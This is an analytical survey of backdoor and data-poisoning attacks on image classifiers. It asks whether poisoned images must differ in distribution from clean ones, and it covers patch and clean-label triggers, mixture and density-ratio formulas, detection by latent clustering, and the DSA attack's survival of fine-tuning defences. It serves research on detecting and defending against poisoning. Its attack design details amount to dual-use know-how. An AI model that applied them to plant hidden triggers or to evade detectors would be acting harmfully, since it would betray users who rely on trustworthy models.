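# Must Poisoned Images Differ in Distribution from Clean Ones? Learning and Detecting Backdoors in Image Classifiers

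## How a backdoor is planted, and three meanings of "distinct"

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model, most often through its training data. The attacker alters a small share of the training examples so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard example, a street-sign classifier that reads signs correctly except that it takes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed-limit sign. The attacker in that paper controlled the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this control is unnecessary. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 gave a success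 rate above 90%, even though the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data.

Much of the later research assumes that the doctored images are statistically distinct from the clean ones. Some attacks are designed to make them so, and many defences rely on it. Whether the assumption is right depends on what "distinct" means and what the distinctness is supposed to be needed for.

### Training, and a patch on 500 photographs

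An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its prediction. The training set is a list of pairs, each an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Training is a search for the parameters θ that make the average loss small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

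Here $L$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction for $x_i$ gets further from $y_i$. To find the parameters, the training program takes a few random pairs, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them, and repeats this many thousands of times. Pairs on which the model does badly affect each adjustment the most. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a label is true or whether the model predicts it from the feature a person would use, so the model can learn to use anything in the pixels that predicts the label.

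CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird, and another 10,000 images for testing. For example, an attacker might pick 500 training images at random, paste the same small patch into a corner of each, and change all their labels to "bird". The 500 images are the poisoned samples, "bird" is the target class, and the poisoning rate, written ρ, is 1%. Most of the 500 show ships, frogs, trucks and so on, so their content doesn't help the network predict "bird", but the patch does. The easiest way to reduce the loss on these images is therefore to learn that the patch means "bird", and the network does this while it learns the ten classes from the other images.

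The attacker needs the model to keep its clean accuracy, the share of untouched test images that it classifies correctly, because a noticeable drop would make the model's owner suspicious or lead them to discard it. The attacker also needs a high attack success rate, the share of test images that the model assigns to the target class once the attacker has added the trigger. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, ran a patch attack on 1% of CIFAR-10 and measured 92.0% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, trained a somewhat different network with and without a patch attack of 150 images. Clean accuracy was 91.5% with the poison and 92.0% without it, a gap that few owners would notice.

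Definitions of attack success vary slightly. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) average over all test images. On CIFAR-10, an attack with bird as its target class would then score almost a tenth even if the trigger had no effect, because a tenth of the test images are already birds. Most experimenters exclude the target class.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

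The patch attack above is a dirty-label attack because the attacker relabels the poisoned images as the target class, which makes most of their labels false. A person can easily see that a ship labelled "bird" is wrong, and a program can help choose which images to inspect. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, from highest loss to lowest. The top 300 included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

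In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct and a person checking them finds no errors. Simply adding a patch to images of the target class, such as photographs of birds, mostly fails. When Tsipras and colleagues patched a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise a bird from its own features, so learning the patch reduces the loss very little.

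To fix this, they distorted the birds slightly before adding the patch, so that a person still sees a bird but the picture is hard for the network to classify. With 75 such images, they got more than 50% attack success on half the classes. The loss on the distorted images without the patch stayed high throughout training, so the network was getting these images right because of the patch and had learned little else about them. Clean-label attacks now need far fewer altered images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reaches up to 95.72% attack success with 20, which is 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

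### The training set as a mixture

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, describe poisoning as a series of coin tosses. For each training example a coin comes up "poison" with probability ρ. If it does, the example comes from the poisoned distribution; otherwise it comes from the clean distribution. The learner receives the examples but never the results of the tosses. In symbols, the distribution of the training pairs is

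$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x,y) + \rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x,y)$$

In the running example ρ is 0.01, and every pair from the poisoned distribution has a patch in x and "bird" as y. Wang, Li and Wong also write the mixture for the images alone, with the labels left out:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) = (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x)$$

These mixture formulas hold whether or not the poisoned and clean distributions differ. If the two were identical, the terms would add up to the clean distribution. Saying that they differ is a further claim, and anyone who makes it has to specify which distributions they mean.

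Whether a poisoned image is distinct also depends on what it is compared with. An image can be typical of the training set as a whole but very untypical of its class. The share of poison changes with the comparison too. It makes up 1% of the whole training set, but a defender who looks only at the images labelled "bird" sees about 4,950 clean ones and 500 poisoned ones, which is 9%. For this reason, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses a separate symbol for the share within a class.

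### Different images, different pairs, different representations

"The poison is distinct" can mean that the poisoned images differ from clean ones even when labels are ignored. The patch is a clear example, because nearly every poisoned image has the same pixel values in the corner and hardly any clean photograph does. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is therefore close to 1.

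Whether poisoned images differ in distribution from clean ones has little to do with how much of each picture the attacker changed. The patch covers only a few pixels, but a change that small can shift the distribution completely. A slight change of viewpoint alters nearly every pixel, but the result may still be an ordinary photograph, leaving the distribution almost unchanged. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) rejected simple geometric transformations as triggers for this reason, since a transformed image can coincide with a clean image of the same scene from another angle.

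The claim can also be about pairs of image and label. If the images differ in distribution, so do the pairs, but the pairs can differ even when the images do not. Suppose the attacker picks 500 CIFAR-10 photographs at random, leaves every pixel unchanged and labels them all "bird". The images still follow the clean distribution exactly, but the pairs do not, because in the clean data a photograph of a ship is labelled "ship".

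Such random mislabelling does not create a backdoor, because the 500 photographs have nothing in common that the attacker could later use as a trigger. Attackers can plant a backdoor by changing labels alone, but they choose carefully which photographs to relabel. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker picks a feature that some images have naturally and relabels the images that have it. For example, the attacker might relabel photographs taken on cloudy days. No pixel in the training set changes, but the relabelled images differ in distribution from photographs in general. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for natural features that set a few images apart from the remaining data, and their attack reduces clean accuracy by less than 1%.

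Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted a backdoor without putting their trigger into any training images. They changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels and got 99.4% attack success, while clean accuracy fell by 1.8%. In a clean-label attack, by contrast, all the labels are true, and the poisoned image-label pairs differ from clean pairs only because the images differ.

Finally, the claim can be about what happens inside the trained network. A network computes in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. The list that enters the last layer, which produces the prediction, is the image's latent representation. It is a kind of summary of the image that emphasizes what distinguishes the classes. Qi and colleagues use the term "latent separability" for the assumption that, in a network trained on a poisoned set,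 the poisoned and the clean samples of the target class form separate clusters of latent representations. A family of defences looks for the extra cluster and removes it.

A faint trigger can produce a large difference of this kind. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, changed a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. In one photograph of an airplane, the pixel is grey and could pass for a bit of cloud. The signal in the raw pixels was too weak for their statistical test to pick out the poisoned images, but in the latent representations the test clearly separated 500 poisoned images from 5,000 clean ones. They argue that training amplifies the pixel's signal because the pixel alone is enough to predict the label. The images' content may also explain part of the difference, since the poisoned images were, for example, airplanes among birds, and the experiment does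 not separate the two effects. However, the test failed on the raw pixels, which contained the same airplanes.

The single-pixel images already differed from clean ones before the network processed them, but the difference was too small for a person to notice and too small, relative to the ordinary variation among photographs, to show up in a simple statistic. The network did not create this difference. It computes the latent representation only from the pixels, so two sources of new images with the same distribution must also give the same distribution of representations. This may not hold for individual training images, because a network can memorise them.

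A working trigger does not guarantee separate representations either. Nguyen and Tran used a slight warping of the whole image as their trigger. Forty people who had learned how the attack works still misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the trained network, the test that had exposed the single pixel failed to separate warped images from clean ones. That attacker had the considerable advantage of controlling the training process. But Qi and colleagues built a patch attack that works through the data alone, with 97.5% attack success, in which the poisoned samples largely mix with the clean samples of the target class. Someone who already knew which samples were poisoned could still see some difference.

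### Learning and detection

Must the poison be distinct for a model to learn the backdoor? Must it be distinct for a defender to find it? Each answer may depend on whether "distinct" refers to images, image-label pairs or latent representations.

A difference between poisoned and clean images could be enough for the network to learn the backdoor but useless to the defender, because the two have different information. During training, every patched image is labeled "bird", so the network can learn even a small regularity if it is reliable. The defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, what the trigger or target class is, or whether there has been an attack at all, and has to find 500 images among 50,000 without throwing out too many good ones.

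The defender, however, can look for any difference between poisoned and clean images. Tsipras and colleagues tried ranking images by loss, which used the mismatch between image and label and did not rely on the patch. The defender can also train a network on the suspect data and examine its latent representations, where a successful attack may have made the trigger easier to see.

The attacker can also use a weaker trigger in the training set than at test time. Tsipras and colleagues planted a faint version of their pattern and then tested the model with the full-strength one. Whenever the faint pattern had an attack success rate above 20%, the full-strength pattern's rate was close to 100%. A defender who inspects the training set sees only the faint version, so the images that plant a backdoor can be much closer to the clean distribution than the images that later activate it.

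## Studies that give poisoned images a distribution of their own

Poisoning images by a random procedure creates a poisoned distribution, even if the procedure leaves every image unchanged. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that a poisoned distribution exists, and need to ask how much it differs from the clean one.

The answers differ in what they claim about the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions. A definition may leave the distance open, so that it could even be 0. An author may claim that it is above 0, meaning that the two distributions differ somewhere. A much stronger claim is that the distance is close to 1, so that clean photographs hardly ever resemble poisoned ones, or exactly 1, so that they never do.

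### A distribution in name only

*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) gives an early definition of the weakest kind. In its setting, a user sends data to an outside company for training and gets back a network with a backdoor. The company inserts the trigger by applying a function to some of the images, and D* stands for "the distribution corresponding to poisoned data". The definition does not require D* to differ from the clean distribution, and Fu and colleagues do not argue that it does.

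Detection in these studies requires a large difference between the poisoned and clean distributions. The goal is a function that flags poisoned images and passes clean ones, both with high probability. Suppose it flags 95% of poisoned images and 5% of clean ones. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The set of flagged images already has a gap of 0.9, so the distance must be at least 0.9. Setting this goal therefore means assuming that the two distributions barely overlap.

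Their detector combines two checks, both trained on clean images. A novelty check flags an image if its latent representation is unusual. The other check replaces the network's last layers with newly trained ones and flags an image if the new layers label it differently from the old ones. This detects an odd pairing of image and label, even if the representation is ordinary.

In seven of eleven backdoored networks, the novelty check alone missed more than 94% of the triggered images. The representations may still have differed, because the check reduced each one to three summary numbers. With both checks, the detector missed at most about 10% of triggered images in ten of the networks, while flagging between 3% and 12% of clean images. In the eleventh, where the trigger was a colour filter over whole pictures of traffic signs, it missed 79%.

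Other studies define poison without giving it a distribution. Guo and colleagues refer only to a set of poisoned samples and its share of the training data. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) defines poison as training data that makes the model behave in ways that clean data alone would not produce.

### Rare images and impossible ones

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) also starts from a weak definition. Under this definition, the attacker applies a "patch function" to clean examples from outside the target class. The permitted functions include one that changes nothing, so the poisoned images could be clean images with false labels.

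However, the condition Manoj and Blum derive for a successful attack is as strong as possible. For problems with two classes, they define a model's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of inputs to which the model could give any labels while still agreeing with the true labels on clean data with probability 1. They prove that this capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoors in their framework. The groups must have zero probability under the clean distribution, because if one made up 0.1% of the clean data, giving it the wrong label would cause errors on that 0.1%.

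In the simplest example, some features are always zero in clean data. A trigger that makes one of them non-zero never occurs naturally, so the model can attach any label to it without losing accuracy. This proves that the poisoned inputs must be distinct from clean ones, but only if the model must agree perfectly on clean data. An attacker who can tolerate a 0.1% loss of clean accuracy could use a trigger that occasionally occurs in clean data.

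*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attackers use "edge-case" images, whose probability under the clean distribution is small but positive. The paper excludes images with zero probability because they are easier to detect. For example, Wang and colleagues collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". CIFAR-10 contains airplanes, but none of Southwest's.

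They also varied the overlap by giving some honest participants the same kind of edge-case images with correct labels. Across five tasks, the attack became weaker as the honest participants' share of these images grew, because training on the correct labels worked against the false ones. The attack was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the images, so the model could learn the backdoor even when correctly labeled images of the same kind were in the training data.

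Having rare images did not reliably distinguish attackers from honest participants. In the airplane experiment, Krum, a defence that selects the participant's update most similar to the others, excluded the attacker, but it also never selected an honest participant who had Southwest photographs.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) similarly divides "semantic" backdoors, which use natural images or their content as triggers. It calls attacks that only flip the labels of ordinary images "in-distribution" and separates them from attacks that use images far from the honest participants' data.

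### Fruit labelled "horse"

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds natural images of something else to one class, without altering any image. The attacker chooses the distribution these images come from. The "horse" class in one of their models also included pictures of fruit and vegetables. They argue that the attacker will want "little or no overlap" with the original images, because overlap would make the model worse at its original task.

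Berta and colleagues give a one-sentence reason for this claim about images. The reason is sound if the attacker labels many ordinary trucks "horse", since the model is then trained on the same kind of picture under two labels. But the possible damage to clean accuracy depends on how common such pictures are. If they make up 0.1% of clean images, misclassifying all of them lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The amount of poison matters too. If correctly labelled trucks far outnumber the false horses, a good model will still classify these pictures as trucks, and the attack will be less successful.

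Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, develop a similar idea from the theory of kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They propose that, in an effective attack, adding data far from the original data has little effect on predictions for the original data. Distance is then enough to preserve clean accuracy, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that it is necessary. Wang, Kundu and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that a good attack should put its poison far from the clean data. Wang, Li and Wong derive a similar preference from the mixture formula.

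Berta and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid the overlap rather than vary it. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority poses as a customer, gives a company a dataset and training instructions, and has to decide whether the company added a backdoor to the model it returns. To prepare, the authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. The clean models differ only in random details such as the order of the training images. For each poisoned CIFAR-10 model, Berta and colleagues picked a target class at random and added a group of images from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with other subjects. They excluded the group that a clean model would most readily assign to the target class.

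The networks learned these backdoors well. The attack success rate averaged 90%, and the poisoned models matched the clean models' 94% accuracy on clean images. Many of the poisoned models also tended to assign unfamiliar images in general to the target class, almost as if it were a class for anything outside CIFAR-10.

The authority tests a model by running it and the pool's clean models on the same images and comparing the scores they give to each class. If the model's median distance from the clean models exceeds a threshold, the authority judges it poisoned. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates the two halves of its pool. Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

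On CIFAR-10, the method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly, for a J of 0.86. Its J was 1.00 when the authority requested adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to cause mistakes. K-Arm, an existing detector that searches for small triggers, got no higher than 0.36.

The authority obtained these results using only ordinary test photographs, with no images of fruit. Although the backdoor images were very different from everything in CIFAR-10 and clean accuracy hadn't fallen, learning them had changed the scores on clean images enough for the authority to identify the model. Poisoned images with a distinct distribution can therefore still affect how a model behaves on clean data.

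A company that expects this test can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean model's scores on clean images. Berta and colleagues included such models in a test on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. J fell to 0.48 when the authority used test photographs, but was 0.72 when it generated images that the suspect model confidently assigned to a class even though their latent representations differed from those of real members. For the "horse" backdoor on CIFAR-10, this search had produced pictures that looked like fruit.

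The search depends on the poison being distinct from the clean images, and it failed on a face-recognition task where the backdoor images were photographs of another person. J was only 0.07, although the attack success rate was 96%. Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of adversarial training may be responsible. Another possible reason is that a stranger's face is much closer to the clean images than fruit is to horses, so the search had a smaller difference to detect. Comparing the models on their training images still gave a J of 0.71.

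### Measuring the distance between two tasks

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, measure distinctness instead of assuming a fixed amount of it. They describe a task as a distribution of image-label pairs. The primary task is the clean distribution, and the backdoor task is what the attacker wants the model to learn. The backdoor distance between them is

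$$d=\sup_{h}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[h(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{backdoor}}[h(x,y)]\Big)$$

Here $h$ can be any function that gives each pair a score from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the largest difference in average score that such a function can produce between the two distributions of pairs. So $d$ is the total variation distance between them.

Their definition of a backdoor implies some difference between poisoned and clean images, because it requires that a clean model not assign the triggered image to the target class. Without this requirement, replacing a ship with a real photograph of a bird would count as a trigger, and every accurate model would count as backdoored.

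The backdoor task includes the clean images too, since the attacker wants the model to keep working on them. It therefore resembles the whole poisoned training set more than the poison alone, and the poisoning rate affects the distance. Rearranging the mixture formula shows how:

$$p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{train}}=\rho\,(p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{poison}})$$

The distance between the clean distribution and the training distribution is thus ρ times the distance between clean and poisoned pairs. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this distance is at most 0.01, even if the poisoned pairs are completely distinct from the clean ones. A small backdoor distance may mean that the poisoned data resembles clean data or only that there is little of it.

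Tang and colleagues control the amount of poisoning with a parameter β, where ρ = β/(1+β). To compare attacks, they divide the distance by β and by the share of clean images that the attacker targets. The result is close to 1 when poisoned and clean pairs hardly overlap. An attacker can lower this result by using triggered images that are more likely to occur naturally, or by making the backdoored model's label probabilities for those images more like a clean model's.

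They compared five existing attacks with one of their own, called TSA, in which the attacker controls training. TSA places triggered images near the boundary between two classes and limits how strongly the model favours the target label. To measure detectability, they used six detectors to tell 200 backdoored models from 200 clean ones, took the best detector's accuracy, and rescaled it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Some detectors examine the model's outputs or weights, and others look for separate groups of latent representations. The CIFAR-10 results below use 500 poisoned images, except in the last column.

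| Attack | Normalized distance | Detectability | Attack success | Attack success with 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99.97% | 38.85% |
| Faint waves, correct labels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98.10% | 9.88% |
| Two images blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86.69% | 45.92% |
| Different trigger for each image | 1.00 | 0.97 | 98.09% | 20.13% |
| Latent representations trained to match | 0.67 | 0.72 | 83.38% | 7.69% |
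| TSA | 0.37 | 0.27 | 99.85% | 79.07% |

Across the six attacks and four datasets, the correlation between distance and detectability was 0.98. Four of the attacks scored close to 1 on both measures, so this correlation depends mostly on the other two. Tang and colleagues then ran TSA at nine settings, from small to large distances, and again found a correlation of 0.98. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a small distance limits how much a backdoored model's outputs and average latent representations can differ from a clean model's. These bounds do not guarantee that a detector will succeed when the distance is large.

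The two measures are not fully independent, because Tang and colleagues estimate the distance partly from the probabilities that the backdoored model gives to triggered images. A model that gives the target label only a slightly higher probability than the other labels therefore counts as closer to a clean one, and the small margin also makes it harder to detect by comparing outputs.

The estimates are also rough, as the researchers acknowledge. By their figures, TSA's triggered images are about one twenty-first as likely under the clean distribution as the original images. Given that ratio, one of their theorems implies a normalized distance of at least about 0.5, above the 0.37 they report. This discrepancy weakens the case that TSA's poisoned images are close to clean data, but not the finding that the detectors struggled with them.

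Attack success did not rise with distance. With 25 poisoned images, TSA succeeded twice as often as the patch, despite having the smallest estimated distance. To make its trigger easy to learn, Tang and colleagues had adjusted it until a small separate network could tell triggered images from the originals. A network could therefore distinguish the two even when their measure put them close together. The attack that matched latent representations was not refined in this way, and it had the lowest success rate of the six with 25 images.

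## What an ideal learner does with a poisoned training set

The TSA results raise the question of how closely poisoned images can resemble clean ones before a model stops learning the backdoor. Wang, Li and Wong answer it for an ideal learner, or Bayes-optimal classifier. This learner has unlimited data and can represent any function, and for every image it outputs the exact probability of each label in its training distribution. They consider it a reasonable model of the victim because large networks can approximate almost any function.

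### From the mixture to a prediction

In the mixture formula, an image x from the clean part has the target label with some probability q(x), which is also the answer an ideal clean model would give. In a dirty-label attack, an image from the poisoned part always has it. To get the probability of the target class, the ideal learner divides the density of x with the target label by the total density of x:

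$$P(\text{target}\mid x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)\,q(x)+\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)+\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $p_{\text{poison}}(x)$ leaves only the density ratio $r(x)=p_{\text{clean}}(x)/p_{\text{poison}}(x)$, which compares how likely the image is under the two distributions:

$$P(\text{target}\mid x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,r(x)\,q(x)+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,r(x)+\rho}$$

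For a photograph of a ship with the trigger, q is 0 because a clean model would never call it a bird. The probability of "bird" is therefore the share of poison among training images like this one. If the training set has 99,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, and images of this kind make up a tenth of each group, then r is 1. There are 9,900 clean and 100 poisoned images of this kind, so the learner gives "bird" a probability of 1%. If they make up only 0.1% of the clean images but still a tenth of the poisoned ones, r is 0.01. There are then 99 clean and 100 poisoned images of this kind, and the probability is about 50%.

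| Density ratio r | ρ = 0.5% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

If a clean model would be certain that the image shows a ship, the ideal learner switches to "bird" when r falls below ρ/(1−ρ), which is about 0.0101 at a poisoning rate of 1%. A dirty-label backdoor therefore needs triggered images to be rare among clean ones. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, r is 0 and the probability of "bird" is 1 at any poisoning rate. Manoj and Blum prove a similar result for learners with finite data. Under their conditions, an attack with such a trigger needs enough poisoned examples, but these can be a vanishingly small share of the training set.

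The threshold also gives a minimum distance between the poisoned and clean distributions. If ρ = 1% and the attack succeeds on 99% of triggered images, the images that the learner switches to "bird" make up 99% of the poison. They are at least 99 times as common among the poison as among clean images, so they make up at most 1% of clean images. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

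The formula requires triggered images to be much less likely under the clean distribution than under the poisoned one. This is not quite the same as placing them in low-density regions of the clean distribution, which is how Wang, Li and Wong describe the condition. An image can be very unlikely under the clean distribution and just as unlikely under the poisoned one, in which case r is 1 and the attack fails. Poisoned images can also occur in clean data. Suppose 0.5% of clean photographs share some natural feature, and the attacker's poison consists of unaltered photographs with that feature, all labelled "bird". Then r is 0.005 for each of them, and at ρ = 1% the learner gives "bird" a probability of 67%. The backdoor works, but the learner also misclassifies the 0.5% of clean photographs that have the feature. Xu and colleagues report that, among existing attacks of this kind, higher effective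 poisoning rates go with larger losses of clean accuracy.

### One condition for both of the attacker's aims

Wang, Li and Wong formalize the attacker's aims as minimizing both the average increase in the target class's probability on clean images and the average amount by which that probability falls short of 1 on triggered images. They show that both quantities are smaller when the density of clean images is low around the poison and the density of poison is low around the clean images.

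The connection is in fact exact. An ideal learner's average probability for "bird" over the whole training distribution must equal the share of training images labelled "bird". Any probability that "bird" fails to get on the poisoned images must therefore turn up on the clean ones:

$$(1-\rho)\times(\text{average increase on clean images})=\rho\times(\text{average shortfall on triggered images})$$

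At ρ = 1%, the increase on clean images is always 1/99 of the shortfall on triggered images. With an ideal learner, anything that improves the attack also reduces its effect on clean images, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one aim against the other.

At low poisoning rates, however, the attacker needs distinct images mainly for one of these two aims, making the backdoor work. If the poison is indistinguishable from clean images, the attack fails completely, but the average increase on clean images is still only about 1 percentage point. Clean accuracy also falls little, because an ideal learner can lose at most ρ/(1−ρ) of it, no matter how the attacker chooses the poison.

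### Where the argument stops applying

Rarity is unnecessary if a clean model already favours the target class. When q(x) is 0.6, the formula gives the target class at least 60%, whatever r is. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) find the same in a simplified setting where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. A trigger that pushes images towards the target class can fool the clean classifier without any poisoning, and they remark that "this is not a backdoor". An experimenter can check for this by showing the triggered images to a model trained only on clean data.

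The formula also assumes that triggered test images come from the same distribution as the poison, which is not true in a clean-label attack. The poisoned training images are birds with a patch, but at test time the attacker shows the model a ship with a patch. A patched ship may have zero density under both distributions, in which case r is 0/0 and the ideal learner's prediction is undefined. The attack works only because real networks generalise from patched birds to patched ships.

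The trigger's strength can also differ between training and test. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained networks at a 5% poisoning rate to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. They varied the strength of a small corner patch in the training images but kept the test patch fixed. As a stronger training patch moved the poisoned images further from the clean ones, clean accuracy rose, but attack success peaked and then fell.

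Flynn and colleagues use linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results, to explain the decline. If the training patch is very strong, a small weight on it is enough to classify the poisoned images as the attacker wants. That weight has little effect on a weaker test patch. Tsipras and colleagues got good results with the reverse, a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time.

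Real learners are not ideal. A linear classifier can only divide the images with a flat boundary, so it cannot give a small region its own label without changing the labels of neighbouring images. Manoj and Blum describe a case where clean data fill the whole space and such a classifier has no capacity to memorise a backdoor. In Seddik and Seddik's setting, which uses two very simple learners and a small share of poison, attack success stays below 100% however strong the trigger is. This ceiling depends on how well separated the two classes are, but by their formula it is never below 97.7%, so the departure from the ideal is small. Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that, with limited data, the size of the shift the trigger causes also matters.

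### The density-aware attack

Wang, Li and Wong built an attack, DSA, that aims for images with a low density ratio and changes each image only slightly. They tested it at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5% on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

Their abstract gives an attack success rate above 99% before any defence, though the detailed results range from 97.8% to 100%. An ordinary patch achieved between 96.1% and 100% in the same experiments, as one would expect from the formula. Hardly any clean photograph contains the patch, so its density ratio is already close to 0 and a better placement can improve little.

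The attacks differed much more after the defender tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of trusted clean images. Wang, Li and Wong used three methods from *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023). All three first replace the last layer's weights with random ones. FE-tuning then keeps the last layer fixed and trains the others, while FT-init trains the whole network. Feature shift tuning, or FST, also trains the whole network but adds a penalty for similarity between the last layer's new weights and its original ones.

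The table shows attack success after FST, with the best of the six other attacks in the main comparison in brackets.

| Dataset | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% (1.5%) | 96.7% (0.2%) | 100% (0.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% (13.8%) | 79.4% (8.6%) | 60.2% (5.2%) |
| GTSRB | 52.2% (0.6%) | 40.2% (0.4%) | 71.3% (0.2%) |
| TinyImageNet | 55.8% (6.8%) | 43.3% (3.1%) | 31.5% (1.3%) |

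In these results, DSA's lead over the strongest other attacks ranges from about 30 to almost 100 percentage points, though Wang, Li and Wong summarise it as 50 to 85. The lead was less consistent with the other two methods. After FT-init on CIFAR-10, DSA still succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and no other attack exceeded 58.1%. But on GTSRB at ρ = 5%, DSA did worse than SSBA, an older attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image. SSBA succeeded 90% of the time after FE-tuning and 88% after FT-init, compared with 75% and 69% for DSA.

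It is not entirely clear which defences these were. An appendix to *DSA* describes FE-tuning as training only the last layer, the opposite of Min and colleagues' method, and its description of FST doesn't match theirs either.

### Can clean data correct a model where there is none?

Wang, Li and Wong attribute DSA's persistence to the scarcity of clean data around the triggered images. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce its loss on clean images. If none of these images resembles a triggered one, a model that classifies triggered ships as birds can have the same loss as one that classifies them as ships, so fine-tuning does not favor the correct model. This argument holds exactly for an ideal learner, because the clean distribution does not determine predictions for images with zero density under it.

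A real network, though, uses the same parameters for clean and triggered images, so adjusting it to clean images can also change how it handles triggered ones. This can weaken a backdoor even when no clean image contains the trigger. For example, FST reduced the success rate of the ordinary patch, which clean photographs don't contain, from 100% to 5.3% or less on CIFAR-10.

Wang, Li and Wong may mean a different kind of distance, since they write that what matters is where triggered images lie in the model's learned representation. But they derive the criterion for images, and they don't measure where DSA's images lie in the poisoned model's latent representations.

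Min and colleagues did examine latent representations, and their results suggest the opposite. They used an attack that blends a faint second picture into each poisoned image. With 10% poison, the poisoned images formed a clearly separate group in a two-dimensional plot of the representations, and retraining only the last layer brought attack success below 5%. With 1% poison, the poisoned images were mixed in with clean images of the target class, and the same retraining left attack success at 99%. FST moved the poisoned images away from the target class and reduced attack success to 0.2%. In these experiments, the backdoor was easier to remove when the representations were more distinct. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distinctness, because the amount of poison also changed.

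DSA's persistence may have another explanation. The attack also favours triggered images that a clean model already leans towards assigning to the target class. Fine-tuning on clean data should make the poisoned model behave more like a clean one. If a clean model would classify these images as "bird", fine-tuning would leave the attack largely intact, and density would have little to do with it. Ruling this out requires knowing how a clean model classifies the triggered images, which Wang, Li and Wong don't report.

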